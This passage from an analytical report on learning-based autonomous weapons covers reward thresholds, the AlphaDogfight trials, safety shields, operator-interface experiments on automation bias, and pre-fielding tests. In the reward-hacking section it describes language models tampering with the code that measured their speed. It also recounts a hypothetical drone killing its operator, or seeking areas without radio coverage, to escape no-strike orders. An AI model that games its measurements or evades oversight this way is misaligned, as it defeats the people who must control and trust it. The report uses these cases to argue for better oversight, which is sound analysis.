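Only the ratio of the two numbers affects the threshold, so multiplying both by ten does not change it. With a = 10 and c = 90, the engineers have decided that destroying nine launchers makes up for one wrong strike. The 100 and 1,000 points in the first example of this aircraft give a threshold of about 0.91.

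This is a judgement about acceptable error, but a lawyer or commander may never see it, because it can consist of two numbers in a training file. If they ask about errors, they will probably hear the classifier's error rate, which is a different quantity. Engineers may also change the ratio for reasons unrelated to law. Early in training, when the policy fires more or less at random, a heavy penalty can teach it never to fire. Cutting c from 90 to 10 might fix this, but it would also lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5.

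Other terms in the reward can move the threshold without anyone touching a or c. A commander who is tired of launchers escaping might reasonably ask for a penalty of m points whenever the aircraft lets one go. Holding fire then earns −pm on average instead of 0, and the aircraft should fire when

p > c / (a + c + m).

With a = 10, c = 90 and m = 50, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The commander asked for fewer missed launchers, but the aircraft now also fires at objects that have up to a 40 per cent chance of being something else.

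Time penalties can have a similar effect. If p is 0.92, firing at once earns 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90 = 2 points on average. If a second pass would settle whether the object is a launcher, looking again and firing only at a real launcher earns an average of 9.2 points, which is 7.2 more. But engineers often want an efficient policy, and they might subtract 0.1 points for every second of flight to save fuel. If the second pass takes 90 seconds, the penalty is 9 points, which exceeds the gain, so the aircraft will fire without the verification that the principle of precautions calls for.

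All these thresholds assume that p is accurate, and a classifier can be confidently wrong.

### Why a fixed ratio cannot express proportionality

The ratio of c to a accounts for mistakes about what the target is, but proportionality also matters when the target is correctly identified. If the aircraft is certain that it has found a launcher beside a clinic, p is 1 and the strike earns 10 points, the same as it would in an empty desert.

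Engineers could add the missing quantities. They could multiply a by v, the military value of this particular launcher, and subtract w points for each of the h civilians whom the strike would probably harm. The aircraft would then fire when

pav > (1 − p)c + wh.

But someone has to choose w. With a = 10, v = 1 and w = 5, destroying a launcher counts as worth harming up to two civilians. Humanitarian law sets no such exchange rate, and commanders would probably refuse to approve one that applied to every attack. The aircraft would also need good estimates of h and v, which its sensors mostly cannot provide.

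Hua is more optimistic. Reinforcement learning already optimises a score, so Hua expects engineers could program a weapon to choose the course of action most likely to comply with the law, at negligible extra cost. Since the law requires feasible precautions, Hua argues that it would also require this optimisation wherever possible. Hua also argues that a weapon might sometimes spare more civilians if nobody could override it.

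The legal half of this argument is strong. If an easy change to the reward would reduce civilian harm, an air force would have trouble explaining why it left the change out. However, deciding what to score is harder than writing the algorithm. Hua's main example is AlphaGo Zero, but the rules of Go determine who has won, and no comparable rules determine whether civilian harm was excessive. Hua also cites a program that gave coherent answers to some questions in bioethics, but coherence doesn't show that the answers were right.

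### The AlphaDogfight trials

The best-documented public case of people writing rewards for air combat is the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in 2019 and 2020. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and eight teams trained software agents to fly simulated F-16s in one-on-one fights. An agent damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a two-degree cone in front of its own nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. An agent that flew below 1,000 feet lost the fight.

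The simulator rewarded only damage, and an untrained agent almost never points its nose accurately enough to cause any. To train the agent that Pope and colleagues describe, Lockheed Martin's team therefore added smaller rewards for partial progress, a method called reward shaping. The team trained three flying policies with different rewards, and a fourth policy that chose among them ten times a second.

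Fighter pilots helped to design the reward for one of the three flying policies, which tried to get behind the opponent and stay in a position that the opponent could not counter. The other two were rewarded for aiming at the opponent but not for being behind it, so they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Experts, among them a former pilot and an Air Force officer, watched a few recordings, and the engineers revised the rewards in response. This is a case of informal end-user guidance shaping a reward.

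The altitude limit shows how a penalty differs from a prohibition. The team subtracted up to 4 points per decision as an agent came close to the floor. The policy that chose among the three flying policies could earn up to 5 points for a good shot. Under the published formula, it gained about 5 points for the shot and lost about 4 for the altitude when it was at 1,200 feet with the opponent perfectly lined up 1,500 feet away. The flying policies had weights that favoured altitude over the shot. The team tested thirteen versions of the whole agent in 300 fights each, and each version lost between zero and seven fights by going through the floor. The version that Lockheed entered in the final had lost none that way.

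Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, won the contest. According to *AI Versus Ace*, its agent had flown four billion simulated dogfights. The agent beat Lockheed's 16–4 in the final in August 2020 and then fought a human F-16 pilot, whom DARPA (2020) identified only by the call sign "Banger". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes Banger as a recent graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. The agent won all five fights, though Banger survived longer in the last one by turning hard. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of that course 5–0.

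Heron's agent won largely by flying straight at its opponent and firing. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reported that it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Pilots in training normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), a manual of training rules, requires pilots to stop a practice engagement if they come within minimum range or drop below minimum altitude.

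Whether this was a failure is debatable. The training rules exist to keep pilots alive during practice and don't apply in an actual dogfight. Nobody had made them part of the contest either. But pilots apply such rules without being told to, while a learned agent has only what its developers put into the reward or the simulator.

In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Heron engineer Ben Bell said the agent was aggressive because it gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and limiting its own risk. If it estimated a 51 per cent chance of a kill as the aircraft met, it would take that chance. This fits the formula above, where equal weights give a threshold of 0.5, although p here is the chance of winning an exchange of fire rather than of having the right target. Bell said the engineers could make the agent give more weight to its own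 safety, which might make pilots more comfortable with it.

The result is weak evidence of how the agents would perform in real combat. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, with no sensor noise, which DeMay and colleagues acknowledge was unrealistic. Banger had to follow the opponent through a virtual-reality headset, but could also pull 9g turns without feeling them. Learning-based agents have since fought practice engagements in a real aircraft, after simulations showed that this was routinely safe.

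Pope and colleagues also found that when they ran the same network on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs differed by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions a second, these differences sometimes grew until a win became a loss. The team suspected rounding and solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. Testers who approve a frozen weapon therefore need to test it on the processor it will carry, not just with the same software.

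### Limits in recent air-combat research

More recent projects have built limits into learned aircraft in several ways, the simplest being a penalty. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) describes a simulated drone that must reach a destination past enemy units. At each step it earns points in proportion to how much closer it has come, and loses points if it has moved away. Ignoring the discount factor γ, these rewards add up to the difference between its starting distance and its final distance, so the drone cannot collect points by flying back and forth. It earns a bonus on arrival. It also loses points if it leaves its assigned airspace or stays under attack for longer than a set time.

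If arriving earns 100 points and a boundary penalty of this kind deducts 20 for leaving the airspace, a drone that can reach its destination only by crossing a neighbouring country will learn to cross it. The engineers could raise the penalty to 1,000, but an error in a turn could still take the drone over the border, because the penalty only influences training and does not stop the aircraft in flight.

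Designers can also restrict what a system can do. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses three manoeuvre policies, chosen for their similarity to core tactics in real engagements and each trained with its own reward. The "engage" policy, for example, is rewarded most for being behind an enemy and pointing at it. A commander or lawyer could plausibly review three manoeuvres one by one, but not every movement that a single unrestricted policy might produce.

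However, policies that are safe separately may not be safe together. Lockheed's team had trained each of its flying policies to avoid the ground, but it also applied the altitude penalty to the policy that chose among them, to stop it from learning to switch in ways that took the aircraft too low. A reviewer who approved each manoeuvre separately would have missed this risk.

The manoeuvre policies in the 2025 project receive information about their own aircraft and the nearest enemy. These inputs are enough for a dogfight, but no reward could teach a policy to avoid an airliner that does not appear in them.

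Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, separates the limits from the reward. In both training and flight, a shield removes unsafe actions before the policy selects one, so the policy cannot take an unsafe action, however high the reward. Rastgoftar demonstrated the method on a simplified model of a hypersonic vehicle with two controls, the throttle and the angle at which the vehicle meets the air.

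The shield has to account for where the aircraft is heading as well as where it is. If the launcher aircraft needs 3 kilometres to turn around and is flying straight at a border 2 kilometres away, it hasn't broken any rule yet, but it can no longer avoid crossing. A good shield would have blocked that course a few seconds earlier. To build one, engineers need an accurate model of how the aircraft moves, and a heavier load or a strong tailwind could make the model wrong.

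These projects deal more with flight safety than with the law of armed conflict. Their limits concern altitude, airspace, time under fire and the vehicle's physics, all of which engineers can measure. The projects show that an aircraft flown by a learned policy can work within limits, but they provide very little evidence of whether it could follow rules of engagement that depend on who is on the ground.

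### High scores for the wrong behaviour

DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour the designers did not intend. In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game. Players scored points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where its boat could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average it outscored human players.

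This problem also occurs in more capable systems. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that some recent language models had cheated on programming tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for instance, a model might tamper with the code that measured the program's speed. Language models are very different from aircraft controllers, but in both cases the developers rewarded a measurement, and the system found a way to improve the measurement without doing the intended task.

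The launcher aircraft could develop a similar fault if the engineers used its own classifier to score it, so that a strike earned points whenever the classifier labelled the target a launcher. Because recognition depends heavily on the viewing angle, the policy might learn to approach lorries from the angles at which they look most like launchers. In a simulator, the engineers can prevent this by scoring each strike against what the object really is. They cannot do this for an aircraft that keeps learning in service, because the evidence about what it destroyed comes mostly from its own sensors.

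The most famous story of a drone killing its operator to earn more reward is hypothetical, so it is not evidence about how any trained system behaves. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a conference in London in May 2023. He described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator when the operator forbade some of the strikes. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

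As a thought experiment, it makes a valid point about rewards. If a forbidden strike earns 0 and a completed one earns 10, the drone can score more by blocking the no-strike order. But a policy can discover this in training only if the simulator's designers include an operator or tower that the drone can hit, and let the drone keep attacking afterwards.

A less dramatic version seems more plausible. Suppose the simulator models radio coverage, operators veto half of the strikes, and the aircraft is allowed to continue its mission when the link fails. A policy that searches valleys with no reception will complete twice as many strikes and earn more reward, but an observer would see only a preference for valleys. A rule that forbids strikes without a link would remove the incentive.

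### What shields, rule-checkers and reviewers miss

A shield would enforce that rule reliably, because the aircraft can detect whether it has a link. It could also enforce a minimum probability for a strike. If the reward makes firing worthwhile above 0.9 and the shield blocks every strike below 0.95, the shield's threshold applies. That threshold is as much a judgement about acceptable error as the ratio of c to a, but a lawyer can find it, read it and ask for a higher one.

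The shield still relies on the classifier for that probability, so it does not block a shot based on a confident mistake. A shield can also prevent the policy from learning to hold fire. During training, the policy receives no penalty for trying to fire at every lorry, because the shield blocks each attempt first. If engineers later loosen or remove the shield, perhaps because commanders complain about missed launchers, the policy may fire at lorries.

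Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed a more ambitious checker in the late 2000s, which he called an ethical governor. It sits between the part of the weapon that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out, and applies rules that people have written. In outline, it works like this:

1. The weapon proposes an attack and passes on what it knows about the target and the surroundings.
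2. The governor blocks the attack if it would break any prohibition, such as a ban on firing near a protected site.
3. It also requires a positive reason to attack, such as an order that covers this kind of target.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians, looks for the weapon or firing position that would cause the least, and blocks the attack if the harm is still too great for the value of the target.

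Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in simulation. Its main attraction for a learning-based weapon is that the rules stay the same when engineers retrain the rest of the system. Lawyers can read the rules, and a record of which rule blocked or allowed an attack would help an investigator.

Like a shield, the governor depends on the accuracy of the information it receives. If the classifier labels a crane as a launcher, the governor checks whether the rules allow an attack on a launcher there, and they may well allow it. A second recogniser would help, but only if its mistakes differed from the first one's, so the engineers should train it on different images and preferably give it a different sensor. The fourth step also needs numbers for civilian harm and military value, so it brings back the exchange rate that w represented in the reward.

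A governor that examines only attacks also does not cover what the aircraft does between them. The policy might learn that low passes make launcher crews easier to find by frightening them out of hiding. If the crews flee into a town, the aircraft has endangered civilians without proposing any attack for the governor to check.

Lawyers and users could catch some of these problems by reviewing the reward before training. They would need it in terms they can judge, since they are more likely to dispute "nine launchers make up for one wrong strike" than "c = 90". Engineers could also show them pairs of missions with their scores and ask whether the higher-scoring one is better. A reviewer would presumably object on seeing that a mission that hit eleven launchers and a school bus scored higher than one that fired no shots.

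But reading the reward does not reveal everything a policy will do to earn it. The people who chose the boat game's score could read it, and the policy's behaviour still surprised them. The combined effect of a time penalty and a second look is also easy to miss in a list of ten terms. Reviewers therefore have to see what the trained policy does, and a few recordings are not enough. If the aircraft does something unacceptable in one flight out of 200, a person who watches ten flights has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it.

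A program can search a million simulated flights for strikes made without a communications link, or for strikes where the aircraft could have checked the target again before firing. It finds only what it is set to search for, so the lawyers and pilots are probably most useful in choosing the searches. They can also point out what the simulator lacks, because if it contains no clinics, for example, no simulated flight can show the aircraft firing beside one.

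## Experiments on operator interfaces

Reviewers will miss some faults in a trained policy, so an air force may want an operator to catch them in flight. Suppose it changes the launcher aircraft so that somebody on the ground sees each detection before the aircraft fires. The designers of the screen and controls determine, long before the flight, which judgements this operator can make. If they show a detection only as an icon marked "launcher", the operator can check that the target is inside the search area, but not that it is a launcher.

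*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) argues that designers of decision aids, particularly military ones, face ethical questions that people do not always recognise as ethical. For the launcher aircraft, at least six choices raise such questions.

| Choice | Possible designs | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Display | An icon on a map, or the sensor picture behind it | Whether the operator can check the target |
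| Uncertainty | A percentage, a warning or nothing | Whether doubtful detections look different from clear ones |
| Silence | The aircraft fires unless the operator objects, or only if the operator agrees | What happens to detections that nobody examines |
| Time | Ten seconds, or as long as the aircraft can circle | Whether the operator can look for contrary evidence |
| Abort | Cancel one strike, or end the flight | How much the operator gives up by stopping |
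| Log | The final decision alone, or also what the operator saw and first thought | Whether an investigator can tell judgement from habit |

### What the operator can see

In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) examined such choices for UNIDIR, using interviews with specialists and research on aircraft, cars and weapons. Puscas writes that an interface should let operators monitor the system's status, understand how it behaves and influence it. With the launcher aircraft, operators could see which vehicle it is tracking, know that it will descend for a closer look, and send it elsewhere.

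Official texts call for interfaces that operators can readily understand, and Puscas warns that designers may take this as a request for simplicity. A clean red icon hides the uncertainty about a half-hidden vehicle from the operator. Filling the screen with data is no better, so designers have to find out what operators need for the job. In studies of reconnaissance drones, for instance, operators wanted to "fly the camera", meaning that they cared about pointing it at the right place, not about steering the aircraft. An operator who can move the launcher aircraft's camera might notice the hook on a crane.

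Learned functions are harder to display than hand-written ones. If a programmer wrote the rule, the screen can show which condition triggered it, such as a radar signal that matches an entry in a stored list. With a deep network, there may be no readable reason to show for a result. The same is true of a learned policy's actions. An aircraft might turn left because turning left in similar states led to high rewards in training, but knowing this doesn't help the operator understand this particular turn.

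### Following wrong advice

An operator who cannot see the machine's reasons has little basis for deciding whether to trust its recommendation. Several experiments have tested how people respond when unexplained recommendations are wrong.

Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, summarises an early experiment by Cummings, who tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight and assigning them to targets. When the computer recommended a solution and the operator had to approve it, operators became significantly less accurate if the recommendation was wrong. Sharkey does not report the size of this effect or the number of operators, so the summary is evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

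In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants a deliberately hard task. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random. Participants did not learn during the task whether they had been right.

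When the robot disagreed, the 135 laboratory participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and the 423 online participants did so 67.3 per cent of the time. Participants' first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of laboratory rounds, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. Participants reversed their decisions about whether to fire at similar rates.

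Making the robot less human barely reduced reversals. Participants reversed their answers in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid. Their confidence in their first answer mattered more. In the laboratory, those who reversed had rated that confidence at 49 per cent on average, compared with 66 per cent for those who did not.

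These figures are alarming, but Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military target identification. Participants could study the returned image for as long as they liked, but nothing in it showed which symbol it had carried. The experiment is therefore a good model of an interface that shows a machine's classification but gives the operator no way to check it, like the icon on the map.

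Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Respondents had 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

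Switching depended on how much respondents knew about AI. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for people with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. But switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Respondents had also identified only 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice, hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject advice.

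### The West Point comparison

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, it uses the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the answer against a guide.

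Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds counted, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. The AI was right in many of the rounds counted. When its advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The cadets were clearly less likely to follow bad advice, but their training may not be the reason. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove such a large difference in skill. The surveys were also three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time.

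Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, which would mean that training does not reduce excessive distrust. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet, and keeping an answer in those rounds did not mean rejecting advice. They describe the rounds as ones in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but they count 516, nearly all of the roughly 524 rounds that would have had AI advice (236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions).

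*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied how people weigh soldiers' lives against civilians', a decision that, unlike identifying an aircraft, has no right answer. The participants were 62 US military cadets who had spent three months working with either a robot or a human adviser in command exercises. They chose among five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, and 30 cadets changed their choice. Then the adviser recommended saving the civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the human had almost the same influence.

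The experiment had no control group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, if officers' judgements about civilian lives depend on which recommendation they read last, the order of messages on a screen is an important design decision. Tossell and colleagues suggest presenting competing values at the same time. For a launcher beside a clinic, the display could show the expected civilian harm next to the military advantage, without a recommendation.

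### Silence and the time to decide

Designers must also decide what the aircraft does if the operator does not respond. In the earlier example with 1,000 vehicles, the aircraft made about 29 detections, on average 9.5 of launchers and 19.8 of other vehicles. Suppose the operator examines 70 per cent of these detections in time and always judges those correctly.

- If the aircraft fires unless the operator objects, it hits all 9.5 launchers and 5.9 other vehicles.
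- If the aircraft fires only when the operator agrees, it hits 6.7 launchers and nothing else.

The operator is equally careful in both cases, but the operator's inattention harms other people on the road under the veto design and the mission under the consent design.

Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons. He considers a time-limited veto unacceptable because it undermines presumptions in humanitarian law that protect civilians. He also rejects the consent design when the machine proposes one target at a time, since people tend to believe a suggestion and look for evidence that confirms it. He could accept a list of targets if the operator has time to deliberate, though a ranked list would tempt people to take the first item. Ideally, in his view, a person with full knowledge of the area deliberates about a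 target before starting any attack.

Sharkey's objection to vetoes is stronger than his objection to consent, because the experiments give very different estimates of how reliable human approval is. If the operator approved false detections at the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent, the aircraft would hit between one and two of the 19.8 other vehicles. At the rates Holbrook and colleagues found, it would hit 12 or 13. These figures only illustrate the range, since neither experiment resembles the aircraft's task and both measure how often people changed their answers rather than all their mistakes. Requiring approval could prevent most wrong strikes or relatively few, depending on whether the operator has information to check the detections against.

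The time an operator has to review each detection depends partly on other design choices. During a two-hour flight, 29 detections give the operator about four minutes for each. If the air force assigns twelve aircraft to the same operator, a new detection arrives about every 20 seconds. A lower strike threshold would shorten the interval further. For comparison, Patriot missile crews in 2003 had ten seconds to veto the computer. An official who approves the threshold and the number of aircraft per operator therefore also decides how long operators have to think, perhaps without realizing it.

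In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues designed a missile strike planning experiment to test whether people under time pressure rely more on automation to cope with the workload. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, respondents switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. But the researchers made those rounds harder by both varying the time and hiding parts of the aircraft, and always put them last, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

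More time does not help an operator whose attention has drifted. Puscas reports that people cannot stay alert for long when they only supervise, and that the problem gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable. A crew that has watched 200 correct strikes has little reason to examine the next one closely, and may have lost the skill to take over. Proposed remedies include messages that prompt operators to check the system and tasks such as searching the picture for particular objects. One expert told Puscas that operators need meaningful work throughout. In the launcher example, the operator could choose where the aircraft searches next, which would also keep them aware of traffic in the area.

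An abort command also depends on the operator's attention. It should let the operator stop a doubtful strike without ending the whole flight, or the operator may hesitate to use it. If a munition takes three minutes to arrive and can turn away only during the first two, the display should show that limit. Otherwise, the operator may keep studying the picture and send the command too late.

### Confidence figures

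Designers often propose showing operators a percentage to help them decide whether to trust a detection. Puscas is sceptical and gives the example of a display showing an 87 per cent probability that something is a legitimate target. It is unclear whether 87 per cent is high enough to justify an attack, or what the other 13 per cent consists of. People may also react differently to "87 per cent certain" and "13 per cent uncertain", though the two are equivalent.

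The rarity of launchers, which makes most detections false, can also make such a figure wrong without the operator noticing. Suppose the engineers trained and tested the classifier on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, and that 87 per cent of the objects it scored at 0.87 really were launchers. The odds were 0.87 to 0.13, or about 6.7 to 1. In an area where only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the starting odds are 10 to 990 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds for the same picture are

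6.7 × 10/990 ≈ 0.068.

That is a probability of about 6 per cent, although the display still shows 87. The software could correct the figure if somebody entered an estimate of local traffic before the flight. That estimate would be a judgement that affects every later decision by the operator.

Verbal labels can mislead too. In the West Point study, cadets switched answers nearly twice as often (8.5 against 4.6 per cent) when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still being tested. The comparable public sample hardly reacted to the label. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cadets have learned to match their trust to a system's quality. But the researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so advisers labelled as well tested were wrong as often as the others. The cadets responded reasonably to a label that had no bearing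 on the adviser's accuracy. If the launcher aircraft's display carries a "tested" mark and the tests covered only desert, the mark will mislead the officers who have learned to take testing seriously.

Puscas cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved performance, including when people had to take over from the machine. Interfaces should therefore still show uncertainty. A warning that the aircraft is viewing a vehicle from an angle missing from its training images would probably be more useful than a percentage, because the operator could respond by requesting another pass. The software would need a separate check for this, because the classifier's probabilities do not show whether the angle was missing from training.

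### Explanations

The display could show an explanation instead of a number. LIME, a popular method, slightly changes parts of an input and measures how the output changes. With a picture, it might cover small patches one at a time and highlight those that most affected the "launcher" score. This can reveal some faults. For example, if the highlighted patches are all bare ground, the operator has good reason to doubt the result.

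Other faults produce convincing explanations. If the classifier mistakes a crane for a launcher because of its long chassis and raised boom, the explanation will highlight those features, and an operator might find that persuasive. Puscas lists this danger and also warns that explanations can reinforce a wrong idea of how the system works, overload people who have little time, or mean different things to different users, and that LIME is sometimes unreliable. Most of the tools are also hard for anyone but machine-learning experts to understand.

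Puscas also warns that a full explanation of a system's output might make any remaining error seem entirely the operator's fault. A developer could point out that the display had highlighted the boom and that the operator approved the strike anyway. This would be unfair to an operator who had 20 seconds and no training in reading such highlights.

Explanations become harder still if the weapon keeps learning, because the operator's understanding, the situation on the ground and the model all change together. Puscas describes an interface design that shows what the system has learned and requests human input when the system is uncertain. Freezing the software keeps the model constant between updates. After an update, however, the icons may look the same even though the model's boundary between launchers and cranes has moved. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at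 Georgetown University, recommends keeping designs consistent and clearly explaining any departures to existing users. For a learning-based weapon, this advice should apply to changes in what the system recognises as well as changes to the screen.

### What a log can show

Holbrook and colleagues could measure deference only because they recorded each person's answer before and after the robot spoke. An ordinary log entry such as "detection, approved, 14:32" would not show whether the operator recognised a launcher or pressed the button out of habit. To show this, the system would have to record the operator's own identification before displaying the machine's, and store both with the picture that was on the screen.

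Asking operators for their own judgment first might also improve the decision. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or giving them one only on request, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. In their own study, however, participants had already committed to an answer when the robot disagreed, and most still changed it. Committing first evidently does little for people relying on a faint memory, though it may help those who can go back to the evidence.

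Engineers may also want to use the operators' approvals in the log as labels when they next retrain the classifier. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three civilian experiments in which people accepted a biased system's recommendations too often. In the third, people who had worked with the system kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and extended the bias to ambiguous cases. If operators of the launcher aircraft learn to see cranes as launchers, their approvals will train the classifier to repeat the mistake, which will then appear to have human confirmation. Engineers should therefore get at least some labels from people who have not seen the classifier's answers.

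### Students, cadets and trained crews

Students and online volunteers are only a limited guide to how professional weapon crews behave. Crews know their equipment, practise together and answer for their mistakes, whereas most participants in these experiments had a few minutes of instruction. In the West Point results, even cadets, who are still students, followed wrong advice about half as often as other young people. The experiments therefore do not establish that a trained crew would reverse two-thirds of its decisions because a robot disagreed.

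But training does not remove the problem. CSET concludes from a case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots. Puscas notes that passive monitoring is difficult even for experienced air traffic controllers, and that some people are better at it than others, so selecting operators helps as well as training them. Professionals therefore also seem to defer to machines and lose alertness, but the size of either effect in a weapon crew remains unknown.

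Professionals may be more prone to trust a weapon too much than the participants were, because the advice in these experiments was often wrong, while a weapon that passed its tests would be right most of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A twelve-minute survey cannot reproduce the trust that builds up over months of correct detections. Crews can also trust a system too little. Accounts of the USS Vincennes shooting down an airliner in 1988 differ on whether the crew trusted its system too much or wrongly rejected a correct identification.

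### Better judgement or more approval

A better display should change which detections the operator approves, but an evaluation can easily fail to measure whether it does. Suppose that with a plain display the operator approves 60 per cent of the true detections and 20 per cent of the false ones. The aircraft hits 5.7 of the 9.5 launchers and 4.0 of the 19.8 other vehicles. The designers then add confidence figures and highlights, and the operator approves 80 per cent of the true detections and 40 per cent of the false ones. The aircraft now hits 7.6 launchers and 7.9 other vehicles.

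Approval rose by 20 percentage points for both correct and incorrect detections, so operators became more willing to approve targets but no better at telling the two apart. If the evaluators asked operators how much they trusted the display, or counted destroyed launchers, they would conclude that the new design had worked. They have to test it on both correct and incorrect detections, including errors that look convincing.

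On the evidence here, displays are more likely to improve operators' judgement if they show something to compare with the machine's answer, such as the raw picture, a second viewing angle or a report about local traffic. Displays that only describe how good or how confident the machine is can easily make operators more or less likely to approve its answer. This is an inference from separate experiments with different participants, none of which compared the two kinds of display on a learning-based weapon.

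In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) call for combining three kinds of control, rather than relying on the interface alone: limits on the weapon, such as its targets, area and duration; control of the environment, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians; and interaction that lets users supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary. Users need enough control to be reasonably certain of an attack's effects and to limit them as the law requires.

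They recommend that states work out how these measures apply in practice, use them to inform any new international limits, and clarify where existing law already restricts autonomous weapons. New rules should build on those restrictions and focus on people's obligations rather than technological fixes. Fifth, they recommend that states consider human control from a weapon's study and development to its purchase.

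Interface designers need to decide early what the operator will have to judge and whether any display could supply the evidence. If a launcher and a crane look the same in the camera images from the height at which the aircraft must fly, redesigning the screen will not help the operator tell them apart. The air force would have to fit a better sensor or keep the aircraft away from places with cranes.

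## Tests and flight trials before fielding

After labelling the images, writing the reward and designing the display, an air force must still find out whether the launcher aircraft is good enough to use. People decide which conditions to test, what counts as a failure and how many failures to accept. These design-time judgements matter more for a learning-based weapon because nobody can work out its behaviour by reading its parameters.

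Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which they define as the level of trust one can have in its performance. They note that the 2012 version of the American directive relied heavily on verification, validation and realistic tests. On this view, a test report is part of human control only if it gives people good reason to trust the machine.

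### Checking the specification and checking the need

Verification checks whether a weapon meets its written specification, while validation checks whether a weapon built to that specification does what its users need. Suppose the specification for the launcher aircraft requires it to find 90 per cent of launchers in daylight and mistake at most 1 per cent of other vehicles for launchers. The aircraft might pass and still be useless because the enemy moves its launchers only at night. POGO, an American watchdog group, similarly describes operational testing as a check on whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets technical specifications.

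Learned functions make verification harder to separate from validation. Nobody has written a specification of what a launcher looks like, so in practice the labelled test images serve as one, and a classifier that repeats the annotators' mistakes will pass verification. To find those mistakes, the testers would have to fly the classifier over real vehicles whose identity they know.

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that hand-written code will never break a given rule. They have no comparable general method for the large networks in learned systems, so they depend mostly on trials.

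### From the simulator to the aircraft

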